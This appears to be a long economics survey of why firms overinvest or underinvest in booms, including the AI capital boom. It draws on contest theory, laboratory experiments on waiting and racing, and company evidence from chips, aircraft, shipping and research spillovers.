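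In the ten-unit market, firms have reason to become more nervous as they expand, since the risk of failure rises from 10 to 50 per cent. Barbarino and Jovanovic were more interested in markets where each success makes the next one more likely. Suppose the chance that a market is at least n units in size is 1/n. The second unit then has a 50 per cent chance of selling, the third a 67 per cent chance, and the tenth, if firms get that far, a 90 per cent chance, so investors are most confident just before the market runs out. If expanding quickly is also costly, so that firms can't build everything at once, share prices climb during the expansion and then crash, which looks like a bubble even though nobody has been irrational. Barbarino and Jovanovic fitted their model to the telecommunications sector from 1971 to 2001, a period that includes the fibre-optic boom.

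A boom can end in a bust even when the market is large. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) uses a different mechanism, in which demand recovers quickly after a bust and sets off another rush to supply it. The booms and busts generally grow with each cycle, while the underlying market remains large throughout.

### When firms spend too little

Firms that ignore the harm they do to rivals also ignore some of the benefits they bring to other firms. Suppose two firms again earn $100 million each and can invest $30 million in research. This time the research raises the investor's profit by $20 million and the other firm's by $25 million, because the other firm can copy part of it. Investing leaves a firm $10 million worse off whatever its rival does, so neither invests. If both invested, each would earn $115 million.

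One can put both effects in a single comparison. A firm invests if its own gain, G, exceeds the cost, C. The investment benefits society if

G − B + S + U > C.

Here B is the profit taken from rivals, S is the spillover to other firms, and U is the benefit to customers that the firm can't charge for. B must therefore exceed S + U for a firm to invest when, from society's point of view, it shouldn't. Stanford Economic Review's *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (2026) focuses on B when it predicts "arms races" in which firms invest too much because they ignore the profits they destroy. Large enough spillovers or benefits to customers, which economists have tried to measure with company data, could reverse that conclusion.

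*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) shows how much the result depends on the choice of economic model. It considers companies that buy computing power to improve the AI models they sell to software developers. A better AI model attracts some developers from rival companies and others from open-weight models, which anyone can download. When developers switch from open-weight models, they gain and no rival company loses a sale. In the paper's standard case, with rivals' investment plans held fixed, this effect is always large enough to make companies invest too little.

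That condition leaves out the racing that produces the BIS result. According to the paper, companies could still invest too much if they charge higher margins than in its standard case, or if their investments prompt rivals to respond. The two models therefore differ less on the facts than on which effects they count. Choosing between them requires knowing how many of an AI company's new customers would otherwise have gone to a competitor, and how strongly competitors react when it builds a new data centre.

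### What temporary optimism can leave behind

A boom based on excessive optimism may also have lasting benefits. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes an economy that can settle at either a low or a high level of capital. Investment in AI expands production and shifts income towards the owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income as they grow richer. At the high level, they save enough to sustain that stock of capital. An economy that starts at the low level will stay there if investors price assets correctly, but a period of overvaluation can move it to the high level.

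Optimism leaves an economy with more capital only if it lasts long enough. Suppose that an economy with less than 150 units of capital tends to return to 100, while one with more than 150 tends to grow towards 200. Optimism adds 20 units a year, starting from 100. If investors lose confidence after two years, the economy has 140 units and falls back to 100. If they lose confidence after three, it has 160 and continues to 200. The people who paid inflated prices lose money in either case, but after the later correction the capital remains, and in Caballero's model workers earn higher wages at the higher level of capital.

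A contest model would count much of the same spending as a loss, because it compares the investment with the returns from the technology itself and leaves out this effect on saving. Caballero instead compares the two levels at which the whole economy could settle. A bubble that bursts early leaves the economy where it started, so his result does not show that bubbles are harmless. The result also depends on how much more people save as they become wealthier. This saving matters particularly for AI chips, which last only a few years, because capital can stay high only if the chips' owners keep replacing them after the optimism has gone.

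## Laboratory experiments: do people wait, race and quit as the theory says?

Most of the models so far assume that firms calculate correctly. Experimenters can test this by having people make small versions of the same decisions for real money.

### Waiting for a better moment

Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009), in *Learning to wait*, tested the advice to wait until a project is worth a certain multiple of its cost. Participants watched a project's value change at random and could invest whenever they liked to receive that value minus a known cost, but the opportunity could disappear at any moment. According to an earlier version of the study, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, 69 people played 80 rounds each.

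In one of the four versions, the right multiple was low, and participants on average invested close to it. In the other three they invested too early, although they waited longer when a longer wait was worth more. By the last 20 rounds they were waiting almost long enough. A company that builds one new kind of factory in a decade gets far less practice than the participants did.

These averages may hide some erratic decisions. Someone willing to invest at 95 should do so the first time the value gets there, but Viefers and Strack (2014), in *Too Proud to Stop*, found that most decisions in a 65-round version of the task did not fit any such rule. For example, if the value had peaked at 100 and slipped back to 95, many participants held out for 100 again, even if 95 was more than they should have needed. Viefers and Strack attribute this to regret at having missed the peak, which makes people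 invest too late rather than too early.

Professional experience doesn't necessarily make people more patient. List and Haigh (2010), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, offered similar contracts to 75 students and 55 traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. A contract cost 10 units and paid 3 immediately, then either a high or a low payoff with equal probability. Participants could buy at once, or give up the 3 units and learn the later payoff before deciding.

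In one contract the payoffs were 16 and 1. Buying at once gains 1.5 units on average, while waiting gains 3, because a participant who waits never pays for the low payoff. A larger high payoff would improve both choices equally, so only the low payoff should affect the decision to wait, which is Bernanke's "bad news principle". In this contract, participants should wait if the low payoff is less than 4. The following totals combine List and Haigh's results for all nine contracts.

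| Low payoff | Best choice | Students who bought at once | Traders who bought at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wait | 17% | 39% |
| 5 or 7 | Buy at once | 75% | 74% |

Both groups responded to the low payoff, and the high payoff had no statistically significant effect on either. But the traders were more than twice as likely as the students to buy at once when they should have waited. Seven of the 18 traders who saw a contract with payoffs of 12 and 1 bought it immediately, although doing so loses half a unit on average. Most of these mistakes came from a few traders who bought every contract at once. When List and Haigh left them out, only 8 per cent made that mistake.

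The mistakes also cost little. A unit was worth 1 cent to students and 4 cents to traders, so buying the first contract too early cost a trader 6 cents on average. At 4 cents a unit, very little of the roughly $47 each trader earned for half an hour can have come from these choices.

A dislike of losing money would also make people focus on the low payoff, so List and Haigh gave students a version in which every outcome was a loss, taken from a starting balance of $25. Of the 75 students, 42 chose the option with the better average in all nine decisions, which suggests that a dislike of losses was not the main explanation.

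Participants in these experiments could learn more just by waiting, but a firm that runs a pilot has to pay for what it learns. People seem to misjudge how much information is worth buying. Descamps, Massoni and Page (2019) found in *Learning to hesitate* that participants gathered too much information when it was expensive and too little when it was cheap. These mistakes cost them 10 to 25 per cent of what they could have earned.

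### Investing early to beat a rival

In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008) added rivals to the timing task. Seventy-two undergraduates played 10 rounds alone and then 25 rounds in groups of three, in which only the first to invest earned anything. Each player knew their own cost, between 50 and 80, but not their rivals' costs. Points were worth 5 cents each in the solo rounds and 15 cents in the group rounds, and participants earned $19.56 on average.

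In theory, a lone investor should have waited until the project was worth 1.5 times its cost in one version of the experiment and 1.8 times in the other. With two rivals, the theory predicts that people will settle for a much smaller profit, almost the same in both versions. That is roughly what happened. When people played alone, they invested at a median project value of about 80 in the first version and 87 in the second. When they had rivals, the median was 66 or 67 in both. The participant with the lowest cost won about 80 per cent of the races.

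Most of this haste was rational, since anyone who waited longer would usually have lost the project to someone else. But the participants also invested sooner as they played. Judging by the rounds in which the value rose high enough to reveal nearly everyone's choice, they first invested at a profit of 7 to 8 points, close to the best fixed margin of 7.5. Over the 25 rounds, that profit fell by roughly 3 points in one version and 5 in the other. Investing sooner reduced their earnings only slightly, and the average stayed close to the prediction.

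Some of the haste persisted after the competition ended. When participants went back to playing alone in the version that required more patience, they invested at an average value of 79, compared with 96 before competing. Anderson and colleagues attribute the drop to the rounds of competition in between. In the other version, the average hardly changed.

The software did not let anyone invest at a loss, so this experiment cannot show whether people would race past the point of breaking even.

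### Spending too much to win

Contest experiments do allow losses. Players receive some money and choose how much of it to spend competing for a prize, with chances of winning in proportion to their spending. Sheremeta (2013) reviewed 30 of these experiments in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*. In 28 of them, players spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount, at which each player's spending is the best response to everyone else's. The excess ranged from 10 to 256 per cent, with a median of 72 per cent.

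Investing the equilibrium amount is already collective overinvestment, and investing more than that is private overinvestment as well. In the earlier example of firms competing for a prize of 100, an excess of 72 per cent would have these effects.

| Number of firms | Equilibrium spending per firm | Average profit | Spending with 72% excess | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 43 | 7 |
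| 4 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 32.25 | −7.25 |

A firm in such a contest should spend less than rivals who overspend. If one rival spends 43, the firm's best response is about 23, and if three rivals spend 32.25 each, its best response is less than 2. Executives who say they must keep up with reckless competitors are therefore assuming something this kind of contest leaves out, such as a loss of existing business.

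The same arithmetic rules out mistaken guesses about rivals' spending as an explanation for the overspending. As Sheremeta points out, a player who guesses too high or too low should spend less than the equilibrium amount. Players also overspend when they can see what their opponent has already spent.

Confusion explains part of the overspending. Someone who chose an amount at random would spend half their money on average, so players with more money would make larger mistakes. In one of Sheremeta's own experiments, four players competed for a prize of 120, and each should have spent 22.5. On average, players who had 60 spent 29.3, and those who had 40 spent 21.0. This may be relevant to companies with a lot of spare cash, although Sheremeta cautions that richer players might also be more willing to spend for other reasons.

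Players also seem to enjoy winning. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, more than 40 per cent of participants still paid to compete for it, and they tended to be the ones who had spent more on the real prize. Some may have paid only because they thought the experimenter expected it.

People also react too little to the number of rivals. Sheremeta cites an experiment by Lim and colleagues in which spending exceeded the equilibrium level by 30 per cent with two players, 61 per cent with four and 230 per cent with nine. Since equilibrium spending per player falls as players are added, these figures imply that each player spent roughly a third of the prize whatever the number of players, and that nine players together spent almost three times what it was worth. If companies behave similarly, a crowded race will be much more wasteful than the theory predicts, even if each company's budget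 looks modest compared with the market it hopes to win.

Players also spend less if they have earned their money rather than been given it, or if they share the prize in proportion to their spending. When two players can talk to each other, they usually agree to spend almost nothing, but such an agreement would generally be illegal between rival companies.

### Entering on the strength of one's skill

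People may also enter contests that they should have stayed out of. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) gave participants $10 each and told them how many entrants could succeed in a market. The top-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If four could succeed, the entrants as a group would break even when nine people entered and lose money when ten did.

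In half of the rounds the ranking was random, and in the other half it depended on puzzles or a quiz. More people entered when it depended on skill, especially in sessions whose participants had known this when they signed up. Participants also forecast how many others would enter, and Camerer and Lovallo concluded from the forecasts that people entered because they expected to beat the competition, not simply because they underestimated it. They seem to have forgotten that the other volunteers were confident too. In sessions where participants had not known in advance that skill would matter, however, entrants still made a profit on average, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to enter too often.

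Six of the eight original sessions were all male. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women and could not reproduce the main result. Advance notice that skill would matter reduced entry instead of increasing it. The women who signed up after this notice did worse than the men on a quiz about sports and current events, and sensibly entered less often. In a second experiment, where participants added numbers, neither the skill ranking nor the advance notice affected entry.

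Founders and executives have also chosen to compete at something they think they are good at, so the original result may still describe some of them. But the result depends too much on the task and the participants to support a general claim that overconfidence causes excess entry.

### Quitting

When a market has too many firms, each may lose money while it waits for another to leave. In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) report on 3,800 such standoffs in the laboratory. The less efficient firms tended to leave first, at close to the times the theory predicted. Participants behaved similarly whether the experimenters described the choice in terms of gains or losses.

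These participants did not have to admit that a project of their own had failed. Researchers call the tendency to keep putting money into a failing project escalation of commitment. In *Real Options and Escalation of Commitment*, Denison (2009) found that people did this less if they had considered real options, including the option to abandon, when they first evaluated the project than if they had calculated only its net present value. This may be because people find it easier to stop if they have already thought of stopping as a normal outcome.

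This supports McGrath and her colleagues' view that options reasoning can improve decisions, and suggests that firms should discuss how a project might end before approving it. It does less to answer Adner and Levinthal, who worried about managers with careers at stake and engineers who ask for another year, because participants in an experiment face neither pressure.

### From small games to large companies

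In a laboratory, researchers can separate the spending that a rational race would produce from overspending. Four firms competing for a prize of 100 would spend 75 in total in equilibrium, and with a 72 per cent excess they would spend 129. Rivalry explains the 75, and mistakes or a taste for winning explain the extra 54. To make the same calculation for a real industry, researchers would need to know what the prize is worth and how spending affects each firm's chance of winning.

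Larger stakes may make companies more careful, since a firm about to spend billions can afford to hire people to work out the odds. Its board and lenders can also refuse to fund the spending, a check that participants in these experiments did not face. But executives spend shareholders' money, which makes them more like the players who received their money from the experimenter than those who earned it and were thriftier. A board that shares its executives' enthusiasm may not restrain them much.

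Long delays are probably harder to reproduce in a laboratory than large stakes. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, an opportunity lasted between half a minute and just over a minute on average, and participants then saw what everyone had earned. A company may wait years for the result of an investment, and by then the managers who approved it may have left and the technology may have changed. Even if people can learn to wait over 80 quick rounds, a company may never get the feedback it needs to learn this.

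## Company data: when firms invest and what early spending earns

Economists who study companies can't see the odds those companies faced. They have to infer a firm's expectations from its past sales, patents or share price, any of which can mislead.

### Do firms hold back when they are uncertain?

Uncertainty usually rises in recessions, so recessions provide a rough test of options theory. If the theory is right, firms should postpone buying equipment until the outlook is clearer. They have less reason to postpone research, because waiting out the recession won't answer the questions that the research would.

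Crouzet and Eberly compared spending on equipment and buildings with spending on research in American data from 1950 to 2024. After removing long-run trends, they found that equipment and buildings had a correlation of 0.73 with private-sector output, while research had a correlation of 0.45. A correlation of 1 means two series move exactly together, and 0 means no relation. In several recessions, including those of 2008 and 2020, research spending grew as a share of output.

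The *Supplemental appendix to "R&D Uncertainty and Cycles"* (2026) compares each period's spending with the assets that firms already had. Equipment and buildings scored 0.38, while research scored only 0.09, which is too low to rule out no relation. Among listed companies alone, the scores were closer, at 0.37 and 0.26, and the difference could be due to chance. The appendix also checks whether steady total spending hid cuts at some companies and increases at others, and concludes that most of the movement came from changes within companies.

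These figures measure how closely spending follows the business cycle, not how far it falls or why. Research budgets consist largely of salaries, and a firm that dismisses a research team may lose much of what the team knows. It might therefore keep the team through a recession even if the research would resolve no uncertainty. Crouzet and Eberly show that uncertainty could explain the pattern, but they don't test it against this alternative.

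A more direct approach is to compare firms that face different amounts of uncertainty. Czarnitzki and Toole (2011), in *The R&D Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, studied 881 German manufacturers between 1995 and 2001, all of which had previously launched a new product. For each firm, they calculated how much new-product sales per employee had varied from year to year, relative to the firm's own average. A firm with annual figures of 50, 100 and 150 would score 0.5. The average score was 0.94, so new-product sales were very erratic.

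Firms with higher scores spent less on research, as the theory of waiting predicts. The effect was about 28 per cent weaker in the most concentrated fifth of industries, where a few firms make most of the sales, than in the rest (−1.94 against −2.68, measured on the logarithm of research spending). It was also about 41 per cent weaker in firms with more than 500 employees than in smaller ones.

Czarnitzki and Toole interpret the first difference as a sign of rivalry. A carmaker with a handful of close competitors has more to lose by waiting, as Pindyck's widget maker did when a rival might take the only place in the market. But the difference fades when comparing the more concentrated half of industries with the less concentrated half. Firms in concentrated industries may also have more secure profits that let them ignore a few bad years, which would produce the same result even if they didn't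 fear rivals.

The study's main weakness is that it uses past sales to measure uncertainty about the future. Poor new products may have caused both a firm's erratic sales and its cuts to research. Czarnitzki and Toole therefore repeated the analysis using the average sales volatility at other firms in the same industry. Greater uncertainty was still associated with less research overall, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect in the concentrated industries or among large firms.

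### Why drug companies seem to do the opposite

Pharmaceutical firms seem to be drawn to uncertain opportunities. McGrath and Nerkar (2004), in *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies*, examined the American patents of 31 large drug companies from 1979 to 1995. A company received its first patent in a field new to it 7,654 times, and in 4,013 of those cases it later received a second. McGrath and Nerkar reason that a first patent might be a lucky accident but a second shows a decision to invest in the field, so they treat the second patent as the purchase of a growth option.

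They then estimated what makes a second patent arrive sooner. With all else held constant, their coefficients imply the following changes in the rate at which companies obtained one.

| Difference between two cases | Change in the rate |
|---|---|
| Competitors hold one more patent each in the field | +23% |
| Ten more competitors hold patents in the field | +6% |
| The first patent belongs to one more technological class | +3% |
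| The company has already entered 100 more new fields | −23% |

One more patent per competitor is a large difference, since the average was less than two. Competition had a positive effect up to about 150 competitors, or nearly five patents each, and few fields were that crowded. McGrath and Nerkar regard a patent that spans several classes as an opportunity with a wider range of possible outcomes. In their view, drug companies behave as options theory predicts, because they pursue these opportunities more readily and slow down when they already have many others to develop.

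A patent is evidence of a discovery, though, not of how much a company spent. If discoveries come easily in some field, many competitors will hold patents there and second patents will come quickly, even if companies ignore one another. The breadth of a patent is also a crude measure of uncertainty. The study doesn't apply Adner and Levinthal's test of whether firms abandon projects promptly. The 3,641 first patents without a successor include some in fields that the company gave up, some in fields where it kept trying without success, and some in fields it had only just entered when the data ended.

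The German and pharmaceutical results are easier to reconcile than they look. Czarnitzki and Toole measured uncertainty about sales, some of which clears up while a firm waits. McGrath and Nerkar mainly studied uncertainty about what a new field of research might yield, which a company can't resolve by watching the market. The firms also differed in size. The median German firm had 110 employees, while the drug companies were among the largest in their industry, and Czarnitzki and Toole found that large firms react less to uncertainty. Both studies also suggest that firms are less inclined to wait when they have strong competitors.

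Uncertainty about what customers want can also increase research, if the research is a way to find out. Ross (2018), in *R&D*, reports on about 550 manufacturers and finds that an uncertain market can lead a firm to delay a launch and spend more on research in the meantime. Only firms whose employees had the expertise to learn from the extra work benefited. The benefits were larger when the research concerned the firm's core business, and smaller in mature markets. Ross doesn't say how large they were, but the pattern fits the distinction between uncertainty that resolves with time and uncertainty that a firm must spend money to resolve.

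### When shareholders gain and lenders worry

Investors' reactions to a new technology can show whether they think it gives a company a valuable option, even before the company uses it. In *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied 800 American companies from 2021 to 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT. They ranked the companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI might do or assist with. The ranking comes from Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang's *Generative AI and Firm Values*, which found that a portfolio favouring the shares of companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI earned 5 per cent in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release.

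Gandhi and colleagues compared the bonds of more and less exposed companies. The interest premium investors required over government debt rose by 6.2 to 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more for each additional standard deviation of exposure. The average premium was 149 basis points, so this is an increase of about 4 to 5 per cent. Yet the more exposed companies' shares outperformed others by about half a percentage point a month for each standard deviation.

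Shareholders and lenders can react differently to the same news because shareholders collect the gains while lenders bear some of the losses. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and owes $60 million. Restructuring around AI has even odds of making it worth $145 million or $50 million.

| $ million | Before | If it succeeds | If it fails | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders | 60 | 60 | 50 | 55 |
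| Shareholders | 40 | 85 | 0 | 42.5 |
| Whole company | 100 | 145 | 50 | 97.5 |

The restructuring lowers the company's total value, so it is private overinvestment, but shareholders gain from it. A rise in the share price is therefore not enough to show that a risky investment is sound, especially at a company with large debts. Gandhi and colleagues found that borrowing costs rose by about 13 basis points in the half of companies with worse credit ratings, with no significant increase in the other half.

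They don't think that shareholders gained mainly at lenders' expense. When they fitted a model to their results, greater uncertainty accounted for only about a fifth of the rise in share prices, and they attribute the rest to expected savings on labour. But they measured market prices, not investment or actual savings. They also reject the idea that exposed companies were simply in danger from more innovative rivals, arguing that these companies' share prices would then have fallen. This assumes that shareholders judged the danger correctly, and if they were too optimistic, bond prices may have reflected it more accurately.

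Kalyani and Li (2026) report in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* that all the growth in capital and research spending among listed American firms came from the largest companies that spoke positively about AI in their calls with investors. Optimism may have caused the spending, but executives who have already committed the money also have a reason to sound optimistic.

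### How much do firms learn, and who keeps it?

A firm that sells early units at a loss needs to know how quickly its costs will fall. For years, economists and industry analysts commonly assumed that the cost of making computer chips fell by 28 per cent with each doubling of output. Irwin and Klenow traced this figure to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 government study, which had compared average prices with total American output. Their estimate, from worldwide data on memory chips, averaged 20 per cent. A firm that expected 28 per cent would forecast that ten doublings would cut its unit cost to 3.7 per cent of the original. At 20 per cent, the cost would be 10.7 per cent of the original, nearly three times the forecast.

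Irwin and Klenow used the quarterly shipments of 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares. In their model, a firm with a larger share charges a price further above its cost. If the price is 100, a firm with the whole market has a cost of about 44, and one with a tenth of the market has a cost of about 94. A new chip usually has one maker at first and many later, so part of the fall in its price comes from shrinking profit margins rather than learning. With one version of the method, the learning rate ranged from 14 to 29 per cent for different types of chip.

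The finding that firms learn about three times as much from their own output as from a rival's can support opposite conclusions. An average of 18 firms made each type of chip. When one of them made another chip, it gained one unit of experience, while each of the other 17 gained about 0.3 of a unit, or roughly five units in total. The firm still had a good reason to produce early, because it gained more than any single rival, but it kept only about a sixth of the experience it created.

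Irwin and Klenow are cautious about treating this as a case for subsidising production. Their estimates don't show how the knowledge passed between firms. If rivals acquired it through joint ventures or by hiring engineers, they may have paid for it, in which case it was not a spillover in the strict sense. They also found that firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, so a government that subsidised its own chipmakers would have helped their competitors abroad.

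The greatest weakness of these estimates is that the costs are inferred from a model of competition. A different model would give different costs and might change the learning rate. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* uses similar data but accounts for chipmakers producing several products at once. It finds smaller learning effects, which are strongest early in a chip's life.

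#### Forgetting at Lockheed

Economists have had detailed production data from the manufacturer for one aircraft, Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed built about 250 TriStars and sold nearly all of them for less than they cost to produce. It lost about $2.5 billion this way over 14 years, on top of its development costs. Lockheed could have justified low initial prices by expecting production costs to fall, but they never fell far enough below the price.

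Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* used these data to test whether experience lasts. In the ordinary learning-curve formula it lasts forever, so the labour hours needed for each aircraft should keep falling. At Lockheed they fell at first, but rose after the company cut production in the mid-1970s. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 39 per cent of its accumulated experience each year, and that only part of what it had learned on one version of the aircraft carried over to the next.

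Suppose a factory has the experience of building 100 aircraft and cuts its output to 10 a year. If it loses 39 per cent of its experience annually, after three years it will have the experience of building only about 43 aircraft, though it has built 130. With a learning rate of 20 per cent, its unit cost will have risen by about 32 per cent. A manager who used the ordinary formula would have expected a fall of about 8 per cent.

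Forgetting makes an early lead less secure and a fall in demand more expensive. A firm that stops receiving orders loses revenue, and then some of the skill it paid for with its early losses. Lockheed was particularly exposed because McDonnell Douglas was selling a very similar aircraft, the DC-10, to the same airlines, so each company's sales deprived the other of practice as well as income.

Benkard's estimate comes from one product at one company, and explanations other than forgetting could account for some of the rise in labour. A factory that keeps its workers when orders fall will use more hours per aircraft even if nobody has forgotten anything. Under either explanation, though, a firm deciding whether to build early can't count on its costs staying low if its sales fall.

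A firm may also produce a great deal without learning much. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the improvement in chip factories to deliberate efforts to raise the share of working chips, not just to production volume. It also finds that some of this knowledge is lost when a firm transfers a new process from the site that developed it. A company that expands quickly to gain experience therefore has to pay engineers to study the results, and should expect to repeat some of the work at each new site.

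#### Early losses from industrial AI

Firms that adopt AI in their factories also seem to do worse before they do better. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to collect data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. The two surveys covered tens of thousands of companies, according to MIT Sloan. Adopters at first became less productive and, in the Census Bureau's version of the paper, less profitable. Early adopters that got through the initial losses later grew faster than other firms on average.

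Brynjolfsson, one of the co-authors, had previously argued that new technologies can seem to lower productivity because accountants don't count the know-how that firms are building. McElheran and colleagues conclude that mismeasurement is not the whole explanation. They found that adopters accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and reduced their workforces, all signs of real disruption in the factories. McElheran told MIT Sloan that this causes friction "particularly for established firms".

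The later gains are harder to interpret because they are measured only among firms that survived. Suppose ten firms with sales of 100 each adopt AI. Three close and the other seven increase their sales to 130 each. The survivors have grown by 30 per cent, but total sales across the original ten have fallen from 1,000 to 910. A firm deciding whether to adopt early needs to know the result for all ten. Firms that adopted AI before 2017 may also have been unusually well managed, and might have grown faster than other firms even without it.

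These technologies were mostly older than generative AI, so the size and length of the dip may not carry over to the systems firms are installing now. But if even the firms that later did well lost productivity at first, a poor result in the first year or two is weak evidence that the investment was a mistake.

### What investors earn when everyone expands

An industry in a boom has high share prices, easy access to money and plenty of new projects. In 2010, Gerard Hoberg and Gordon Phillips published a study of what followed booms in American industries, using data on listed companies from 1972 to 2004. They identified booms by comparing each industry's share prices, investment and new financing with the levels expected from its companies' characteristics. They then compared industries that had many competitors with those that had few.

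In competitive industries, booms led to sharply lower cash flows and to poor returns for shareholders, even after adjusting for risk. In concentrated industries, the pattern was weak and mostly not statistically significant. Stock analysts' forecasts were also too optimistic during booms in competitive industries. Hoberg and Phillips suggest that companies and investors in these industries don't fully account for how rivals' expansion will reduce profits.

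Cash flows can fall without anyone having made a mistake, because firms should expand when their industry becomes unusually profitable, and that expansion should lower profits. The poor share returns and biased forecasts are the evidence of error, since investors who had foreseen the fall would have paid less for the shares. Even so, investor enthusiasm could produce both while managers sensibly used cheap money to build. Applying the result to an industry where a handful of firms do most of the spending would also require further evidence, because Hoberg and Phillips found little effect in such industries.

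#### Why the shipping cycle looks like a mistake

Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson measured returns on investment more directly in their 2015 study of dry bulk shipping, which carries cargoes such as coal, grain and iron ore. The ships are fairly standard, owners can hire them out at published rates, and there is an active second-hand market. Greenwood and Hanson could therefore calculate what an owner earned by buying a ship at almost any time between 1976 and 2010, counting both hire income and the change in the ship's resale value.

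When shipping earnings were high, ship prices rose and owners ordered more ships. Buyers at those times went on to earn unusually low returns. New ships take a year or more to build, so owners who ordered in response to high freight rates all received their ships after rates had begun to fall, partly because the new ships added to supply.

An example shows how this kind of mistake differs from a sensible expansion. Suppose a ship costs $100 million and owners need it to earn $10 million a year. A surge in demand raises each ship's annual earnings to $16 million, but every ten new ships will reduce them by $1 million. If owners correctly anticipate one another's orders, they will order 60 ships and earnings will return to $10 million. If they expect only half as many orders as there will be, they will order 120 ships and each ship will earn $4 million.

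Earnings fall in both cases, and both would look like a glut to an outsider. But the owners who forecast correctly still earn the return they needed, while the others have invested more than was in their own interest. High earnings should therefore predict falling earnings, but they should not predict poor returns on the ships unless buyers repeatedly make mistakes.

A rational race doesn't explain poor returns of this kind. In the theoretical contests and races to be first, rivalry used up most of the profit, but no firm expected to do worse by entering than by staying out. A firm may accept a poor return on a new investment if it is protecting an older business, as in the example of two firms that would both rather hold back. An individual shipowner has no such reason, because the fleet is so large and its ownership so widely spread that one owner's order hardly affects the rates. An owner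 who orders nothing suffers no more from the glut than one who orders. The first owner to order also doesn't win a patent or keep the others out.

Another possible explanation is that owners accept lower returns in good times, when they have plenty of money and are less afraid of risk. This could explain somewhat lower returns, but Greenwood and Hanson's estimates imply that buyers at the height of the largest booms could expect to lose money. Even an investor with very little fear of risk would do better to keep the money in the bank.

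Greenwood and Hanson fitted a model in which shipowners make two errors. They expect high demand to last longer than it does, and they underestimate how much their competitors will build. Fairly small errors were enough to produce large swings in prices and orders, because every owner made them at once. Camerer and Lovallo reported an error similar to the second in their entry experiments, but Danková and Servátka could not reproduce that result, so the evidence from shipping is stronger.

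This evidence still comes from one industry, shipping, and only a few booms. The largest boom ended in the 2008 financial crisis, which shipowners can hardly be blamed for failing to predict. Shipowners also know their product well and can easily look up how many ships are on order. Firms investing in a new technology may not know the eventual demand or their rivals' plans, so they might make larger mistakes. Those mistakes would be harder to prove, because nobody has several earlier cycles to learn from.

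### When the benefits go to other firms

Unlike investment in ships, research often produces knowledge that other companies can use. In 2013, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen studied whether one firm's research does more to help other firms or to take away their customers. The two effects are hard to separate because companies that can use each other's discoveries are often competitors.

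They solved this problem by measuring two kinds of closeness. Two firms are close in technology if they patent in the same fields, and close in the market if they sell the same kinds of product. For example, a maker of phones and a maker of electric cars might both research batteries without competing for customers. Spillovers should show up among firms that are close in technology, and business stealing among firms that are close in the market.

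Bloom and colleagues studied 715 American firms from 1981 to 2001. A simple comparison might have been misleading, because a promising discovery can lead many firms to increase both their research and their sales. They therefore also used changes in federal and state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was.

They found both effects, but the spillovers were much larger. An extra $100 of research brought the firm that paid for it about $21 a year, some of it at its rivals' expense, and brought society as a whole about $55. In 2019, Brian Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen extended the analysis to more recent years and estimated a return of about 14 per cent for the firm and 58 per cent for society. They also found that spillovers seemed larger between 1995 and 2004, which included the internet boom and its collapse.

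These estimates are a serious objection to the claim that competition makes firms spend too much. On this evidence, firms usually invest less than would be best even for companies as a group, because the firms that pick up the knowledge gain more than the rivals lose.

The objection applies to research, but much of the spending in a technology boom goes on buildings and equipment. Suppose an industry spends $100 billion, of which $20 billion is research. Using the 2013 figures, other firms gain a net 34 cents a year from each dollar of research, or $6.8 billion in all. If the other $80 billion creates no spillovers or benefits that customers don't pay for, this gain could offset business stealing of up to 8.5 cents a year per dollar of buildings and equipment. If research is only $5 billion of the total, the gain could offset less than 2 cents per dollar.

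The returns are also averages over many firms and years. In a rush to develop the same technology, several laboratories may make the same discovery within months of each other, and the second and third add little to what others can learn. However, Bloom and colleagues found that research by large firms produces larger spillovers than research by small firms, which tend to work in technological niches where few others can use the results. The best case for heavy spending by a large company may therefore be that other companies will benefit, which gives its own shareholders little reason to support it.

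## What executives say about their reasons, and how far to believe them

Company accounts don't show whether a firm built a data centre to protect an old business or to copy a rival, so researchers have also asked executives how they make decisions. The answers are informative, but some come from surveys run by companies that sell the technology, and others from executives who have a budget to defend.

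### How many firms calculate the value of an option?

*How Do CFOs Make Capital Budgeting and Capital Structure Decisions?* describes a survey that Graham and Harvey first published in 2001. They contacted about 4,440 companies, and 392 finance chiefs replied. About 75 per cent said they always or almost always used net present value to evaluate projects, and 57 per cent said they used the payback period, the time a project takes to return its cost, that often. More than a quarter said they always or almost always used real options.

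That last figure surprised Graham and Harvey, because the method was new and mathematically complicated. They thought most of these companies probably used it to think about strategy rather than to calculate a value. They had asked only whether a firm took a project's real options into account, so a finance chief who had considered whether the firm could stop a project halfway might have said yes. They also cite Alexander Triantis's survey of about 35 companies that used real options, only about a third of which were trying to calculate precise values.

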